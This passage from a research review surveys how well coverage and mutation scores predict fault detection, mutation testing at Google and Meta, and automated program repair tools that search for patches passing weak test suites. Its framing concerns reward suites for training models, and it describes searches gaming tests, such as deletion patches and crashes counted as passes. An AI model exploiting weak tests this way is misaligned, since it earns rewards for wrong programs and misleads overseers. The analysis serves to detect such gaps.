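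Across projects, τ between statement coverage and mutation score was 0.82 for the developers' suites and 0.54 for Randoop's. For branch coverage, it was slightly lower, at 0.77 and 0.52. The best-fitting line put the mutation score at 0.87 times statement coverage, so a suite with 80% coverage should kill about 70% of the mutants. The study reports that this line explains 94% of the variation, which makes the fit look better than it is because the researchers forced the line through zero. The percentage then measures the improvement over predicting a score of zero for every project. The usual comparison is with predicting the average score, which is harder to beat.

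Suite size, measured in lines of test code, was so closely correlated with project size that the researchers included only one at a time in their model. Neither improved predictions based on statement coverage, but suite size did improve those based on branch coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that this is weak evidence, because it is hard to separate the effects of two correlated predictors in a regression.

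Some of the correlation between coverage and mutation scores also comes from how mutants are generated. Mutation tools produce a fairly constant number of mutants per statement. If every statement had the same number of mutants and a suite killed every mutant it reached, its mutation score would equal the share of statements it executed. Real faults may not be spread so evenly. Groce and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the GitHub study, warned that coverage may therefore correlate better with mutants than with faults.

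The correlation was also weaker in the 41 projects whose tests executed at least 80% of the statements, where τ fell to 0.46 for statement coverage and 0.36 for branch coverage. These lower figures are more relevant to suites for short programming problems, which often execute nearly all of the code, as the three tests for clamp did.

### The quarrel over the normalised score

On a web page with the same title as the GitHub paper, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), Gopinath argued that the low correlation Inozemtseva and Holmes found between coverage and the normalised score is unsurprising. The score is divided by the number of mutants in executed code, which depends directly on statement coverage, to remove the effect of coverage. If this succeeds, the result should not correlate with coverage.

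A later essay, *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?*, makes the point with a thought experiment in which tests kill every killable mutant they reach. Suites with higher coverage would kill more mutants, but every suite would have a normalised score of exactly 1. Coverage would therefore show no correlation with the normalised score, even though it would be a perfect guide to how many mutants a suite kills.

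This is a good objection to the normalised figures, but the essay's claim that the correlation dropped only for them is too strong. The raw correlations also fell, Joda-Time's to about zero.

The two designs also differ in how much coverage can vary. Suites from different projects range from almost no coverage to almost full coverage. Random sets of 100 tests from a single project tend to have similar coverage, and this narrow range lowers the correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. Coverage can therefore distinguish well-tested projects from badly tested ones but still be a poor guide to which of two similar suites is better.

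### Mutants: the same bugs, with size held fixed

In 2014, Just and colleagues found a correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection across 357 faults, but they let the number of tests vary. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues reused 231 of those faults, leaving out the ones that took more than an hour per test suite to run. They added 68 real faults from four C projects, including the text-search tool grep. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones. They then drew 10,000 random suites of varying size, up to a fifth of the pool, and another 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool.

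When test suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, which agrees with the 2014 result. They dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when suite size was fixed. Papadakis and colleagues concluded that the stronger correlations came from suite size, a confounder that affects both mutation score and fault detection.

| Study | Suites | Outcome | Size free to vary | Size taken into account |
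|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inozemtseva and Holmes | 31,000 random subsets, five projects | mutants | τ of 0.81 to 0.95 (raw score) | generally moderate, about zero for Joda-Time |
| Gopinath and colleagues | developers' own, about 250 projects | mutants | τ of 0.82 | size adds nothing to statement coverage |
| Just and colleagues | 35,141 generated, 357 faults | real faults | usually moderate or strong | not tested |
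| Papadakis and colleagues | random subsets, 299 faults | real faults | mostly 0.35 to 0.75 | mostly 0.05 to 0.20 |

Other results in the 2018 study favour mutation scores. Papadakis and colleagues ranked suites of equal size by mutation score and compared the top tenth with all the suites of that size. The top suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. The average gains were 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. A statistical model that used both suite size and mutation score also predicted detection significantly better than a model that used either one alone, though none of the models predicted it well.

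They attribute the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants, which count as much towards a mutation score as the few relevant ones. For half of the faults, at least one mutant failed almost exactly the same tests as the fault (a similarity of 0.9 or more out of 1), but only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5.

### Whether size is a confounder

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve both disputes in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. The eight authors include people from three of the four studies, and the fourth team shared its data with them.

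They begin with cause and effect. A confounder has to influence both the score and fault detection, but the correlations alone cannot show that suite size plays this part. Other explanations fit them equally well:

- Developers may write tests in order to reach more code. The suite grows as a result, so coverage drives size.
- Extra tests may find more faults because they reach more code and kill more mutants. Size then works through the score, and holding size fixed hides part of what the score measures.
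- Developers who want to test well may write more tests and better ones, which raises size, coverage and fault detection together.

The correlation would fall at fixed size in all of these cases. In the extreme case, if every new test added exactly one percentage point of coverage, suites of equal size would always have equal coverage, so coverage could not correlate with fault detection among them. Size and coverage would also predict fault detection equally well, so no one could tell which of them "explains" it. In slides on the paper, Chen and colleagues call asking which one does an "ill-posed question". Random sampling comes close to this situation, because the number of tests drawn determines both the probability of detecting the fault and the range of likely mutation scores.

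The number of tests is also a poor measure of how much testing a suite does. A developer can put ten checks into one test or split them into ten tests without changing what the checks catch. When developers in the 2014 study exposed a bug, they were about as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one. Gopinath's essay adds that copying every test doubles a suite's size without improving it, and that fixing a broken test can improve coverage without adding a test. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that suites written by language models tended to have lower mutation scores when they had more tests (a correlation of −0.31).

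Chen and colleagues also object that nobody builds a suite by drawing a set number of tests at random. Developers write tests to check a new feature, reproduce a bug or cover some code. Tools such as Randoop and EvoSuite use the tests they have already generated to guide the next ones. Results from random subsets may not carry over to suites built in these ways.

These arguments weaken the case that a lower correlation makes the score useless, but they do not show that the score is useful. Groce and colleagues had a good reason to ask about size, because if size accounts for the correlation, it would be easier just to count the tests. Answering their question requires comparing test suites of equal size without relying on a correlation coefficient.

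### Why the correlation has a ceiling

The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's, equals 1 only when all the points lie on a rising straight line. Mutation scores take many values, but a suite either detects a given fault or misses it. If detection is recorded as 1 or 0, the points lie on two horizontal lines, and no sloping line can pass through them all. The coefficient therefore stays below 1 even in the best possible case, where every suite above a certain mutation score detects the fault and every suite below it misses it.

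Chen and colleagues give the maximum for scores that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

```
r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))
```

Here p is the probability that a suite detects the fault, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. If half of the suites detect the fault, z is 0 and the maximum correlation is about 0.80. The maximum falls as p moves towards 0 or 1, to 0.58 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and to 0.27 when p is 0.99. When p is 0.99, even a score that perfectly separated the suites that detect the fault from those that don't would correlate only weakly with detection.

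They work through one Closure Compiler fault, Closure-100. Its pool has 6,068 tests, 23 of which detect the fault. A random suite of 10% of the pool has 607 tests and detects the fault if it includes at least one of the 23. If N is the number of tests in the pool, K the number that detect the fault and n the number drawn, the probability is:

```
p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)
  = 1 − C(6045, 607) / C(6068, 607)
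  ≈ 0.91
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each of the 23 tests has a 90% chance of being left out, so the chance that all 23 are left out is approximately 0.9^23, or about 0.09, which matches the answer from the formula. For this p, z is about −1.35. The numerator of the formula for the maximum is then about 0.40 and the denominator about 0.71, so the correlation cannot exceed roughly 0.56.

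The next table applies the two formulas to the four sample sizes for which Chen and colleagues list the correlation they observed.

| Share of the pool drawn | Probability of detection | Maximum correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The observed correlation and its maximum both fall by almost three quarters from the first row to the last, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Larger suites nearly always detect the fault, which leaves few misses to predict. Chen and colleagues advise against correcting for this by dividing by the maximum, because the true maximum depends on how the scores are distributed. Still, the decline in this table doesn't show that mutation scores become less informative as suites grow.

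Closure-100 is not unusual. At 11 of the 20 fixed sizes in the 2018 study, most faults had a detection probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. For suites containing 10% of the pool, the maximum was below 0.1 for 15% of the faults.

Some faults pulled the averages down much further. In JFreeChart, 42% of the tests in the pool detect the fault Chart-24, so every sampled suite containing at least 5% of the pool detected it. A correlation is undefined when the outcome never varies, but the analysis recorded it as zero. Only one test detects Lang-51, a fault in Commons Lang. The correlation for that fault was 0.39 when suite size varied and between 0.57 and 0.70 when size was fixed. If size were a confounder that inflated the correlation, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for every fault.

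Lang-51 also shows that the formula's limit is only approximate. Only one test detects the fault, so a 5% sample detects it with probability 0.05. The formula gives a maximum correlation of 0.47 for that probability, but the observed correlation was 0.57. The mutation scores evidently did not follow a bell curve. One possible reason is that the detecting test also kills many mutants that other tests miss, which would divide the scores into two clusters.

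The ceiling on the correlations only partly explains why they are weak. For Closure-100, they were only a little over half of the possible maximum, so some suites with high mutation scores missed the fault while others with lower scores caught it.

### Choosing tests at equal size

In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues measured how often suites detected the fault instead of using correlations. They used the same 231 Java faults but only the developers' tests. To build a suite by coverage, they picked tests at random and kept each one that executed code no earlier test had reached, stopping when no test could add coverage. They built other suites the same way with mutants, keeping each test that killed a mutant no earlier test had killed. They repeated each procedure 100 times per fault and checked after every added test whether the suite detected the fault. For suites chosen at random,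 the formula for p directly gives how often they detect the fault.

This method records suite size without fixing it in advance, so suites can still be compared at equal size. On average, choosing tests by coverage did at least as well as choosing them by mutants until coverage was exhausted, and both beat random choice. Coverage likely did this well because a test that reaches new code is the first that could expose a fault there, whereas a new mutant may be in code that earlier tests have already run.

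Suites that kill every killable mutant detect more faults than suites with full coverage, but they are also much larger, so the researchers tested whether the extra tests were any better than other tests. They extended the full-coverage suites in two ways. One added another full-coverage set built from the remaining tests, and the other added tests that killed the surviving mutants. Using coverage first and then mutants gave the highest probability of detecting faults at every suite size, ahead of repeated coverage, mutants alone and random choice. Google's developers already worked in a similar way.

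The researchers also cut down suites that detected the fault. Most suites that still killed all the same mutants kept the ability to detect it, while suites that kept only the same coverage lost much of that ability. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that mutants provide information beyond coverage, because the study used real faults and included random suites of the same size in the comparison.

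As in the 2014 study, every pool already contained at least one test that exposes the fault. The result therefore shows how to pick good tests from an existing pool, but not whether a new test written to kill a surviving mutant would also expose the fault.

### The chance that killing a mutant catches the fault

Just and colleagues classified each fault as either coupled to some mutant or not. Chen and colleagues instead use probabilistic coupling, the probability that a test detects the fault given that it meets a certain goal. The goal can be killing a particular mutant or executing a particular piece of code. They estimate this probability as the share of tests that detect the fault among all the tests in the pool that meet the goal.

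Their example has one fault, four tests and four goals:

| Goal | Tests that meet it | Probabilistic coupling |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | all of them detect the fault | 1 |
| g2 | two, one of which detects the fault | 0.5 |
| g3 | none of them detects the fault | 0 |
| g4 | no test meets this goal | 0 |

They then take the highest value, here 1, as the measure for the whole set of goals, since every test that meets g1 detects the fault. An average would be misleading, because g3 and g4 may concern other parts of the program and other undiscovered faults.

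The same calculation works for the version of clamp that ignores its limits when lo is negative. The tests are the five earlier ones plus clamp(-5, -3, 3), the only one that exposes the fault. Two of the six, clamp(1, 2, 3) and clamp(-5, -3, 3), kill the mutant that returns 0 instead of lo. Only one of these exposes the fault, so the mutant's coupling is 0.5. All six tests kill the mutant that reverses the first comparison, so its coupling is only one in six. No other mutant has a coupling above 0.5, so that is the value for the whole set. Under the stricter definition, the same fault counted as uncoupled.

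Across the 231 faults, the highest coupling value was close to the probability of detection that the researchers obtained from much slower simulations. This value is only an approximation because one test can meet many goals at once, and the measure treats each goal separately.

The value also depends on which tests are in the pool. Adding clamp(0, 1, 3) to the six tests would lower the coupling from one half to one third, because the new test kills the same mutant but misses the fault. The measure requires a known fault and tests that detect it, so it can show which mutants would have led a tester to past bugs, but it cannot give the probability of catching an undiscovered bug.

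### What the evidence supports

Groce and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that people use coverage figures for several purposes, such as comparing two suites, choosing which test to add next, or deciding whether a suite is good enough to stop adding tests. The studies in this dispute support some of these uses much better than others.

A higher mutation score is a reason to prefer one of two suites for the same program, even at equal size, but it is far from a guarantee that the suite is better. For 93 of the 231 Java faults, Papadakis and colleagues found no significant advantage for the top-scoring suites. The replication study *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* also found a link between mutation score and bug detection in suites written by language models when size was ignored. Coverage helps when one suite executes code that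 the other misses, but not when both execute all of the code.

The best-supported use of the scores is choosing which test to add. Tests that reach unexecuted code should come first, followed by tests that kill surviving mutants. This advice does not depend on the argument about confounding, because Chen and colleagues compared the methods directly on test suites of equal size.

Judging a single suite is much harder. Only Gopinath and colleagues studied this directly, and they predicted the share of mutants killed. None of the four disputed studies estimates how many real faults a suite with a mutation score of, say, 90% would miss. Papadakis and colleagues found that neither mutation score nor suite size predicted real fault detection well, even when combined.

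A training task usually comes with only one test suite, and even a perfect rank correlation between mutation scores and false acceptance rates would not reveal that suite's rate. Suppose three suites accept 5%, 10% and 20% of wrong programs, and their mutation scores rank them in the right order. If they accepted 10%, 20% and 40% instead, the rank correlation would be the same, but each suite would reward twice as many wrong programs.

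## Mutation testing in daily use at Google and Meta

Google and Meta both run mutation testing on production code and use surviving mutants to decide which tests to add. Neither uses an overall mutation score to certify its tests, partly because of the computing it takes and partly because of the time it takes people. Both reasons apply to anyone who wants to check a test suite before using it as a reward.

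### Why a full score costs too much

The computing time mutation testing needs is the number of mutants multiplied by the time it takes to run the tests for each one. Google has about two billion lines of code. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 150 million test executions a day for 40,000 code changes. In a random sample of 5,000 changes, conventional mutation testing would generate a median of 820 mutants per change. At that rate, a day's changes would produce about 33 million mutants, not counting mutants in unchanged code.

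A tool can stop testing a mutant as soon as one test kills it, but it can't report a survivor until every relevant test has passed, which can take a lot of computation. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* reports more than 33 million runs of test targets for almost 400,000 mutants in its analysis of past bugs, or about 80 runs per mutant. A test target is a group of tests, sometimes thousands, that Google's build system runs together. The researchers had already excluded 222 bugs because more than 500 targets depended on the code changed for each one.

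Sampling reduces the number of mutants that have to be run. The same study cites research from around 1980 which found that tests written to kill a random tenth of the mutants are almost as effective as tests that kill all of them. But a person still has to spend several minutes on each mutant that survives. Petrović and colleagues call the mutation score "neither concrete nor actionable", since a developer who learns that it is 80% still doesn't know which test to write. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, an earlier paper on Google's experience, concludes that killing every mutant takes too much effort and that a developer's rational goal is only to improve the test suite.

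### Mutants that nobody should kill

When Google first showed developers a sample of surviving mutants, the developers classed 85% as unproductive. An unproductive mutant is either trivially equivalent to the original or killable only by a test that would not improve the suite. For example, a mutant might change the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 items to 16. The list grows when it needs more room, so it behaves the same for users. A test that checked the initial capacity would kill the mutant, but it would also fail whenever somebody changed the capacity for a good reason. In a reward suite, this test would reject correct programs that chose another capacity.

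Google's system avoids these mutants with more than a hundred handwritten rules that mark code as uninteresting. The rules classify simple statements directly, and a compound statement, such as a loop, counts as uninteresting only if everything inside it does. One rule covers any call to a function whose name starts with "log", because such calls usually just record what a program is doing. The researchers checked 100 places where this rule applied and found that it was correct in 99.

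Other rules detect particular kinds of equivalent mutant. A collection's size is never negative, so changing "size equals 0" to "size is at most 0" has no effect. Deleting code that stores results for reuse slows a program but doesn't change its answers.

Petrović and colleagues estimate that the rules for logging, timing and configuration settings raised the share of productive mutants from about 15% to 80%, and that later rules raised it to 89%. The team accepts that some rules also suppress useful mutants, because there are always far more mutants than anyone could review. The percentages come from developers' clicks, and developers gave feedback on only 66,798 of the 2.1 million mutants they were shown, or about 3%, so the productive share among the rest is unknown.

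### From a code change to a review comment

At Google, another developer reviews almost every code change before it joins the main code base. The mutation system runs when the author sends the change for review:

1. It finds the changed lines that existing tests execute. It skips the others, since the coverage tool already reports them and every mutant there would survive.
2. It removes code that the rules mark as uninteresting.
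3. It makes at most one mutant on each remaining line by replacing an arithmetic, logical or comparison operator, inserting an operator such as "not", or deleting a statement or block.
4. It runs the tests that execute the mutated line.
5. It shows some of the survivors as comments on the change, up to seven times the number of changed files.

A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with a mutant, and either of them can click "Not useful". In the sample of 5,000 changes, limiting mutants to one per line cut the median number of mutants per change from 820 to 77, and the rules then cut it to 7.

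Allowing only one mutant per line usually loses little information. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* reports that on more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. The system can also choose the mutation operator that has worked best in similar code. Compared with random choice, this made a mutant over 40% more likely to survive and almost 50% more likely to get a "Please fix".

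Existing tests killed 87.5% of the nearly 17 million mutants in the 2021 data. Petrović and colleagues warn that this percentage is not a mutation score, because the system never generates most of the possible mutants. Better selection of mutants would also lower the percentage, even if the tests stayed the same.

### How developers responded

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* examined 14.7 million mutants from 662,584 changes to 446,604 files, going back to 2014. It compared these changes with 8.8 million changes from projects that had coverage reports but no mutation testing. The researchers measured test writing by counting the separate blocks of test code edited in each change, because line counts vary too much between programming languages. They defined a file's exposure as the number of earlier changes in which developers had seen mutants in that file.

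Developers edited more test blocks on average as exposure to mutants increased (a rank correlation of 0.9). In the comparison group, where exposure meant earlier coverage reports, the correlation was −0.24. Because the 0.9 describes averages, individual files may vary much more. New mutants were also less likely to survive in files with more exposure (a correlation of −0.50), which suggests that developers were not just writing tests for the particular mutants they had seen.

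The researchers ruled out larger changes and a push for higher coverage as explanations. But projects chose whether to use mutation testing rather than being assigned at random, so the teams that opted in may have cared more about testing from the start.

A follow-up, *Please fix this mutant* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2023), traced 2,806 surviving mutants through 1,538 code reviews. By the end of review, tests killed 38% of all these mutants and 60% of those that a reviewer had marked "Please fix". Other comments and tools also prompt developers to add tests, so the mutants may not be the only reason for the added tests.

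The researchers read 60 reviews in which mutants marked "Please fix" had survived. In 27, the code's author argued that the test wasn't worth writing, and in 16 the author put the work off. In three, specialised tests that the system doesn't run had already caught the mutant. In the other 14, the author tried to kill the mutant and failed. The mutated line had moved during the review, so the system did not generate the mutant again, and the author mistook its absence for success. Google has since changed the system to follow mutated code when it moves.

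### Past bugs at Google

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* examined 1,502 recently fixed, high-priority bugs to find out whether mutants could have prevented them. The researchers generated every mutant the rules allowed on the lines affected by each fix, in both the buggy and the fixed versions. Under a definition of coupling similar to Just and colleagues', 1,043 of the bugs (70%) were coupled to at least one mutant. Existing tests already covered the changes that introduced these bugs, so a coverage report would not have revealed the gap in the tests.

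This is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found in open-source Java programs, and it comes from a larger collection in four languages. But Just and colleagues had removed unrelated edits from each fix, while the Google study used whole changes, with a median of 46.5 affected lines. Some of the coupled mutants may therefore have been in code unrelated to the bug.

The study concludes that mutation testing would have reported a coupled mutant when the bug was introduced. That is plausible, but preventing the bug would have taken more. The live system would have had to select that mutant or a similar one and show it to the developer. The developer would then have had to act on it by writing a test that both killed the mutant and exposed the bug.

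The researchers examined 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs by hand. Stronger versions of the existing operators might have represented 14 of them, and new operators another 13. Many of those 13 bugs used the wrong variable or function name, but operators that swap names can quadruple the number of mutants. No obvious operator existed for the other 23, which included subtle configuration errors and mistakes in a high-level specification.

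### Meta's mutants for a chosen kind of fault

In 2021, researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, tried to get fewer and more relevant mutants by deriving mutation operators from changes that had introduced bugs in the company's own code. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, these mutants survived more often, but the operators applied to less of the code.

Meta's newer system, ACH, uses a language model instead of fixed operators to create mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of use in late 2024 to protect Android code from privacy faults in products including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, received a class, its existing tests and an earlier privacy bug, and was prompted to introduce a similar bug. ACH kept the mutant only if it compiled and passed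 all the existing tests. The model then judged whether the mutant was equivalent to the original. If it judged that the two differed, it wrote a test that had to pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes examined | 10,795 |
| Mutants generated | 31,677 |
| Mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| – identical to the original code | 2,246 |
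| – judged equivalent by the model | 1,016 |
| – no answer from the model | 1,173 |
| – judged different by the model | 4,660 |
| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

The researchers checked the equivalence filter against their own judgement on several hundred mutants. With "unsure" counted as "equivalent", the filter had a precision of 0.79 (65 of the 82 mutants it labelled equivalent were equivalent) and a recall of 0.47 (it found 65 of the 137 equivalent mutants). It often classified a mutant as non-equivalent because the model that wrote the mutant had added a comment saying there was a bug, without changing any code.

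Stripping out the added comments and discarding mutants identical to the original raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Foster and colleagues caution that these figures don't show that the model is good at judging equivalence, because most of its mutants either obviously changed the program's behaviour or didn't change the code at all. Subtler mutants could be much harder to classify. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies the same task in several programming languages.

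Mistakes by the filter do little harm in ACH. If it lets an equivalent mutant through, the system wastes computing time trying to kill it, but engineers see only tests that have killed a mutant. Discarding a real fault does more harm because the test for it is lost too. Mistakes would matter more for a mutation score. Those 571 tests correspond to 12% of the 4,660 mutants that the model classified as not equivalent. The hand check suggests that only about 3,897 of these were classified correctly, which raises the share to 15%.

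### What Meta's engineers thought of the tests

Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). WhatsApp engineers accepted 50 of 91 and Messenger engineers 90 of 100, a gap that Foster and colleagues attributed to differences in team culture. Reviewers rated only 36% of the tests as possibly or definitely related to privacy. They accepted many others because they covered new code or checked an awkward special case. Acceptance measures engineers' opinions, and two months was too short to learn how many later bugs the tests would catch.

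Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage. A developer who kept only tests that raised line coverage would have discarded these, even though each one caught a planted fault that the existing tests missed. However, the tests that reviewers rejected tended to add no coverage or to cover only trivial code.

Foster and colleagues also tried tests from TestGen-LLM, an older Meta tool that aims only to raise coverage. TestGen-LLM had produced tests for 32% of the classes and ACH for 5.3%, but TestGen-LLM's tests killed only 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH's killed 15%. ACH's lead is unsurprising, since it writes its tests to kill these particular mutants. About 70% of the mutants that TestGen-LLM missed were in classes for which it had written no tests.

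ACH treats the current code as correct. If that code contains a privacy bug, a new test may require the buggy behaviour, and ACH cannot detect this. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), also from Meta, calls such tests "hardening" tests because they protect existing behaviour against later changes. It argues that researchers have neglected "catching" tests, which would find bugs in new code just before it is added to the product. Catching tests are harder to generate because the old version can't be used to decide what the new code should do. Meta has since described its work on them in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026).

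Meta still presents mutants mainly as a way to get better tests. Its 2025 paper *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* describes taking relevant mutants that no existing test catches and using them as prompts to generate new tests.

### The same costs for a reward suite

Mutation testing takes little computing time on short programming exercises. The programs are small, and Kiele and colleagues' rule-based tool generated only about 17 mutants per HumanEval problem. Reviewing the 179 mutants that survived even the extended tests is harder. At five minutes each, one person would need about 15 hours to decide which are equivalent. Tasks based on large software projects would add the computing demands that Google faces.

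Random sampling works well for estimating the average survival rate across a collection of tasks. With 400 randomly chosen non-equivalent mutants, a survival rate of 12.5% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Google's surviving mutants can't provide such an estimate, because the system picks mutants that are likely to survive and interest a reviewer. Meta's can't either, because ACH discards every mutant that the existing tests catch.

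An average is also a poor guide to individual tasks. If 400 mutants were spread over 1,000 tasks, at least 600 tasks would have none, and a model in training could be earning rewards for wrong programs on any of those. Finding the weak test suites requires mutants for each task and someone to judge the surviving mutants.

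## Automated program repair, where search was run directly against test suites

Programmers introduced the bugs in Defects4J and at Google by accident. Training a model on test results is closer to a search, because it favours whatever code passes the tests. Software engineers ran searches of this kind long before language models could write code. In automated program repair, a tool takes a faulty program and its test suite, tries many edits, and returns one that makes every test pass.

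### How GenProg searches

The best-known of these tools is GenProg, which Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. It needs a program, some tests that the program passes, and at least one test that it fails because of the bug. The search has five steps:

1. GenProg records which statements the tests execute, and looks for places to edit among those that the failing tests reach.
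2. It creates a set of variants by random edits. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one statement with such a copy.
3. It runs the tests on each variant and computes a score from the number of tests passed.
4. It selects variants at random, favouring those with high scores, then combines and edits them to produce the next set.
5. It stops when a variant passes every test or the time runs out. As Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *GenProg*, it then removes any edits that the repair doesn't need.

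GenProg edits a program using only statements that already appear in it, on the assumption that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.

The score also often gives the search little guidance. Most bugs in GenProg's main benchmark have a single failing test, so a variant can score higher than the unrepaired program only by passing every test, and partial progress toward a repair doesn't raise the score. A second tool, RSRepair (also published as TrpAutoRepair), tries single edits at random, and a third, AE, searches deterministically.

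In 2012, GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source C programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. SIGEVO, an association for research on evolutionary computation, put the average cost of a successful repair at $7.32 in rented computing in its announcement *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

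### Most of the repairs did not pass the tests

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches from all three tools and reran the tests, this time comparing the programs' outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches passed, along with 44 of the 120 RSRepair patches they examined and 27 of AE's 54.

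The test scripts caused the rest. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and did not examine the image. GenProg's search produced 137 wrong patches that passed these scripts.

Another 167 came from the PHP programming language. PHP's test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP, so each patch could affect its own test results. If a patch crashed PHP while the script was running, GenProg's harness wrongly counted the crash as a success.

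Like the clamp suite without its assertions, the libtiff scripts would have looked normal in a coverage report, but mutants that damaged only the image would have survived.

### Most of the patches that passed were wrong

Qi and colleagues then examined the patches that did pass. Five of GenProg's 110 were correct, along with four of RSRepair's 44 and three of AE's 27, so around nine in ten or more of each tool's accepted patches were wrong. Two of the researchers, Long and Rinard, had built competing repair tools, but the team produced a test that exposes each wrong patch, so the result doesn't depend on their opinion of the code.

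Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or returning early from a function. Kali, a tool built to test how far deletion alone could go, can only remove a statement, make a condition always true or always false, or insert an early return.

| Tool | Bugs with a reported repair | Bugs with a patch that passes | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
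| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others. Deletion works because a suite often contains one test that triggers a fault in some feature and no test that needs the feature to work, so removing the feature makes the suite pass. In one libtiff bug, a faulty integer overflow check rejected valid input. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that would let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary work, such as setting lookup table elements to whole numbers.

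For 78 of the 105 bugs, these suites rejected every patch that Kali tried. But a search can go wrong if even one incorrect patch passes, and these tools had many to try. Kali considered up to about 1,700 patches per bug, and the other tools had tens of thousands available. Suppose a suite accepts only one wrong program in 1,000. A developer who makes a single mistake will almost certainly fail a test. A tool that tries 1,500 wrong programs has a 78% chance (1 − 0.999^1500) of finding at least one that passes, if each attempt is independent of the others. Real attempts aren't independent, since edits to the same untested feature tend to pass or fail together, but the comparison explains how a suite can catch most accidental mistakes and still accept a wrong patch found by search.

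Qi and colleagues also tried to fix the suites by correcting the scripts and adding tests that exposed the known wrong patches. They then reran GenProg wherever it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none.

The first round suggests that adding tests for known wrong programs may not be enough to repair a reward suite. The second round ended the false acceptances, at least for those runs, but the stronger tests did not lead GenProg to any more correct repairs.

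### One wrong patch in detail

Qi and colleagues studied large programs with whatever tests the developers had written. Smith, Barr and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, using homework from an introductory C course. They collected 998 faulty student versions of six small programs, for which the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one suite of six to nine tests from the assignment's description. The researchers built the other with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program to find inputs that execute particular branches. They added tests by hand where necessary to reach 100% branch coverage of the instructor's solution. A repair tool could then use one suite to repair a program, and the researchers could check the result with the other.

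One assignment was to return the median, or middle value, of three numbers. A student's version worked except when n3 was the median and n1 was larger than n2, in which case it reached the end without returning anything. GenProg repaired it using the KLEE suite and produced this:

```
int med(int n1, int n2, int n3) {
    if ((n1 == n2) || (n1 == n3) || ((n3 < n1) && (n1 < n2)))
        return n1;
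    if (n2 < n1)
        return n3;
    if ((n2 == n3) || ((n1 < n2) && (n2 < n3)) ||
        ((n3 < n2) && (n2 < n1)))
        return n2;
    if ((n1 < n3) && (n3 < n2))
        return n3;
}
```

The second condition is the mistake. If n2 is smaller than n1, the median could be any of the three, but the program usually returns n3. All six KLEE tests pass anyway. Only one of them, med(2, 0, 1), has n2 smaller than n1, and there n3 happens to be the median.

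The repaired program fails two of the instructor's tests. It returns 8 for med(6, 2, 8) and 2 for med(8, 6, 2), when both answers should be 6. The repair fixed one case but broke these two, which the student's original program had handled correctly.

Branch coverage does not reveal this, because the KLEE suite covers every branch of the instructor's solution and every decision outcome that can occur in the wrong patch.

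Mutation testing would have revealed the gap in the KLEE tests. With a different random seed, GenProg produced a correct program from the same student's code by returning n3 whenever neither n1 nor n2 was the median. That program checks whether n1 lies between n2 and n3, with n2 the smallest. A mutant without this check passes all six KLEE tests, because none of them has the numbers in that order. Any test that kills the mutant must use that order, so it will also expose the wrong patch, which returns n3 there just as the mutant does. The probabilistic coupling between the mutant and the wrong patch, as Chen and colleagues define it, is therefore 1.

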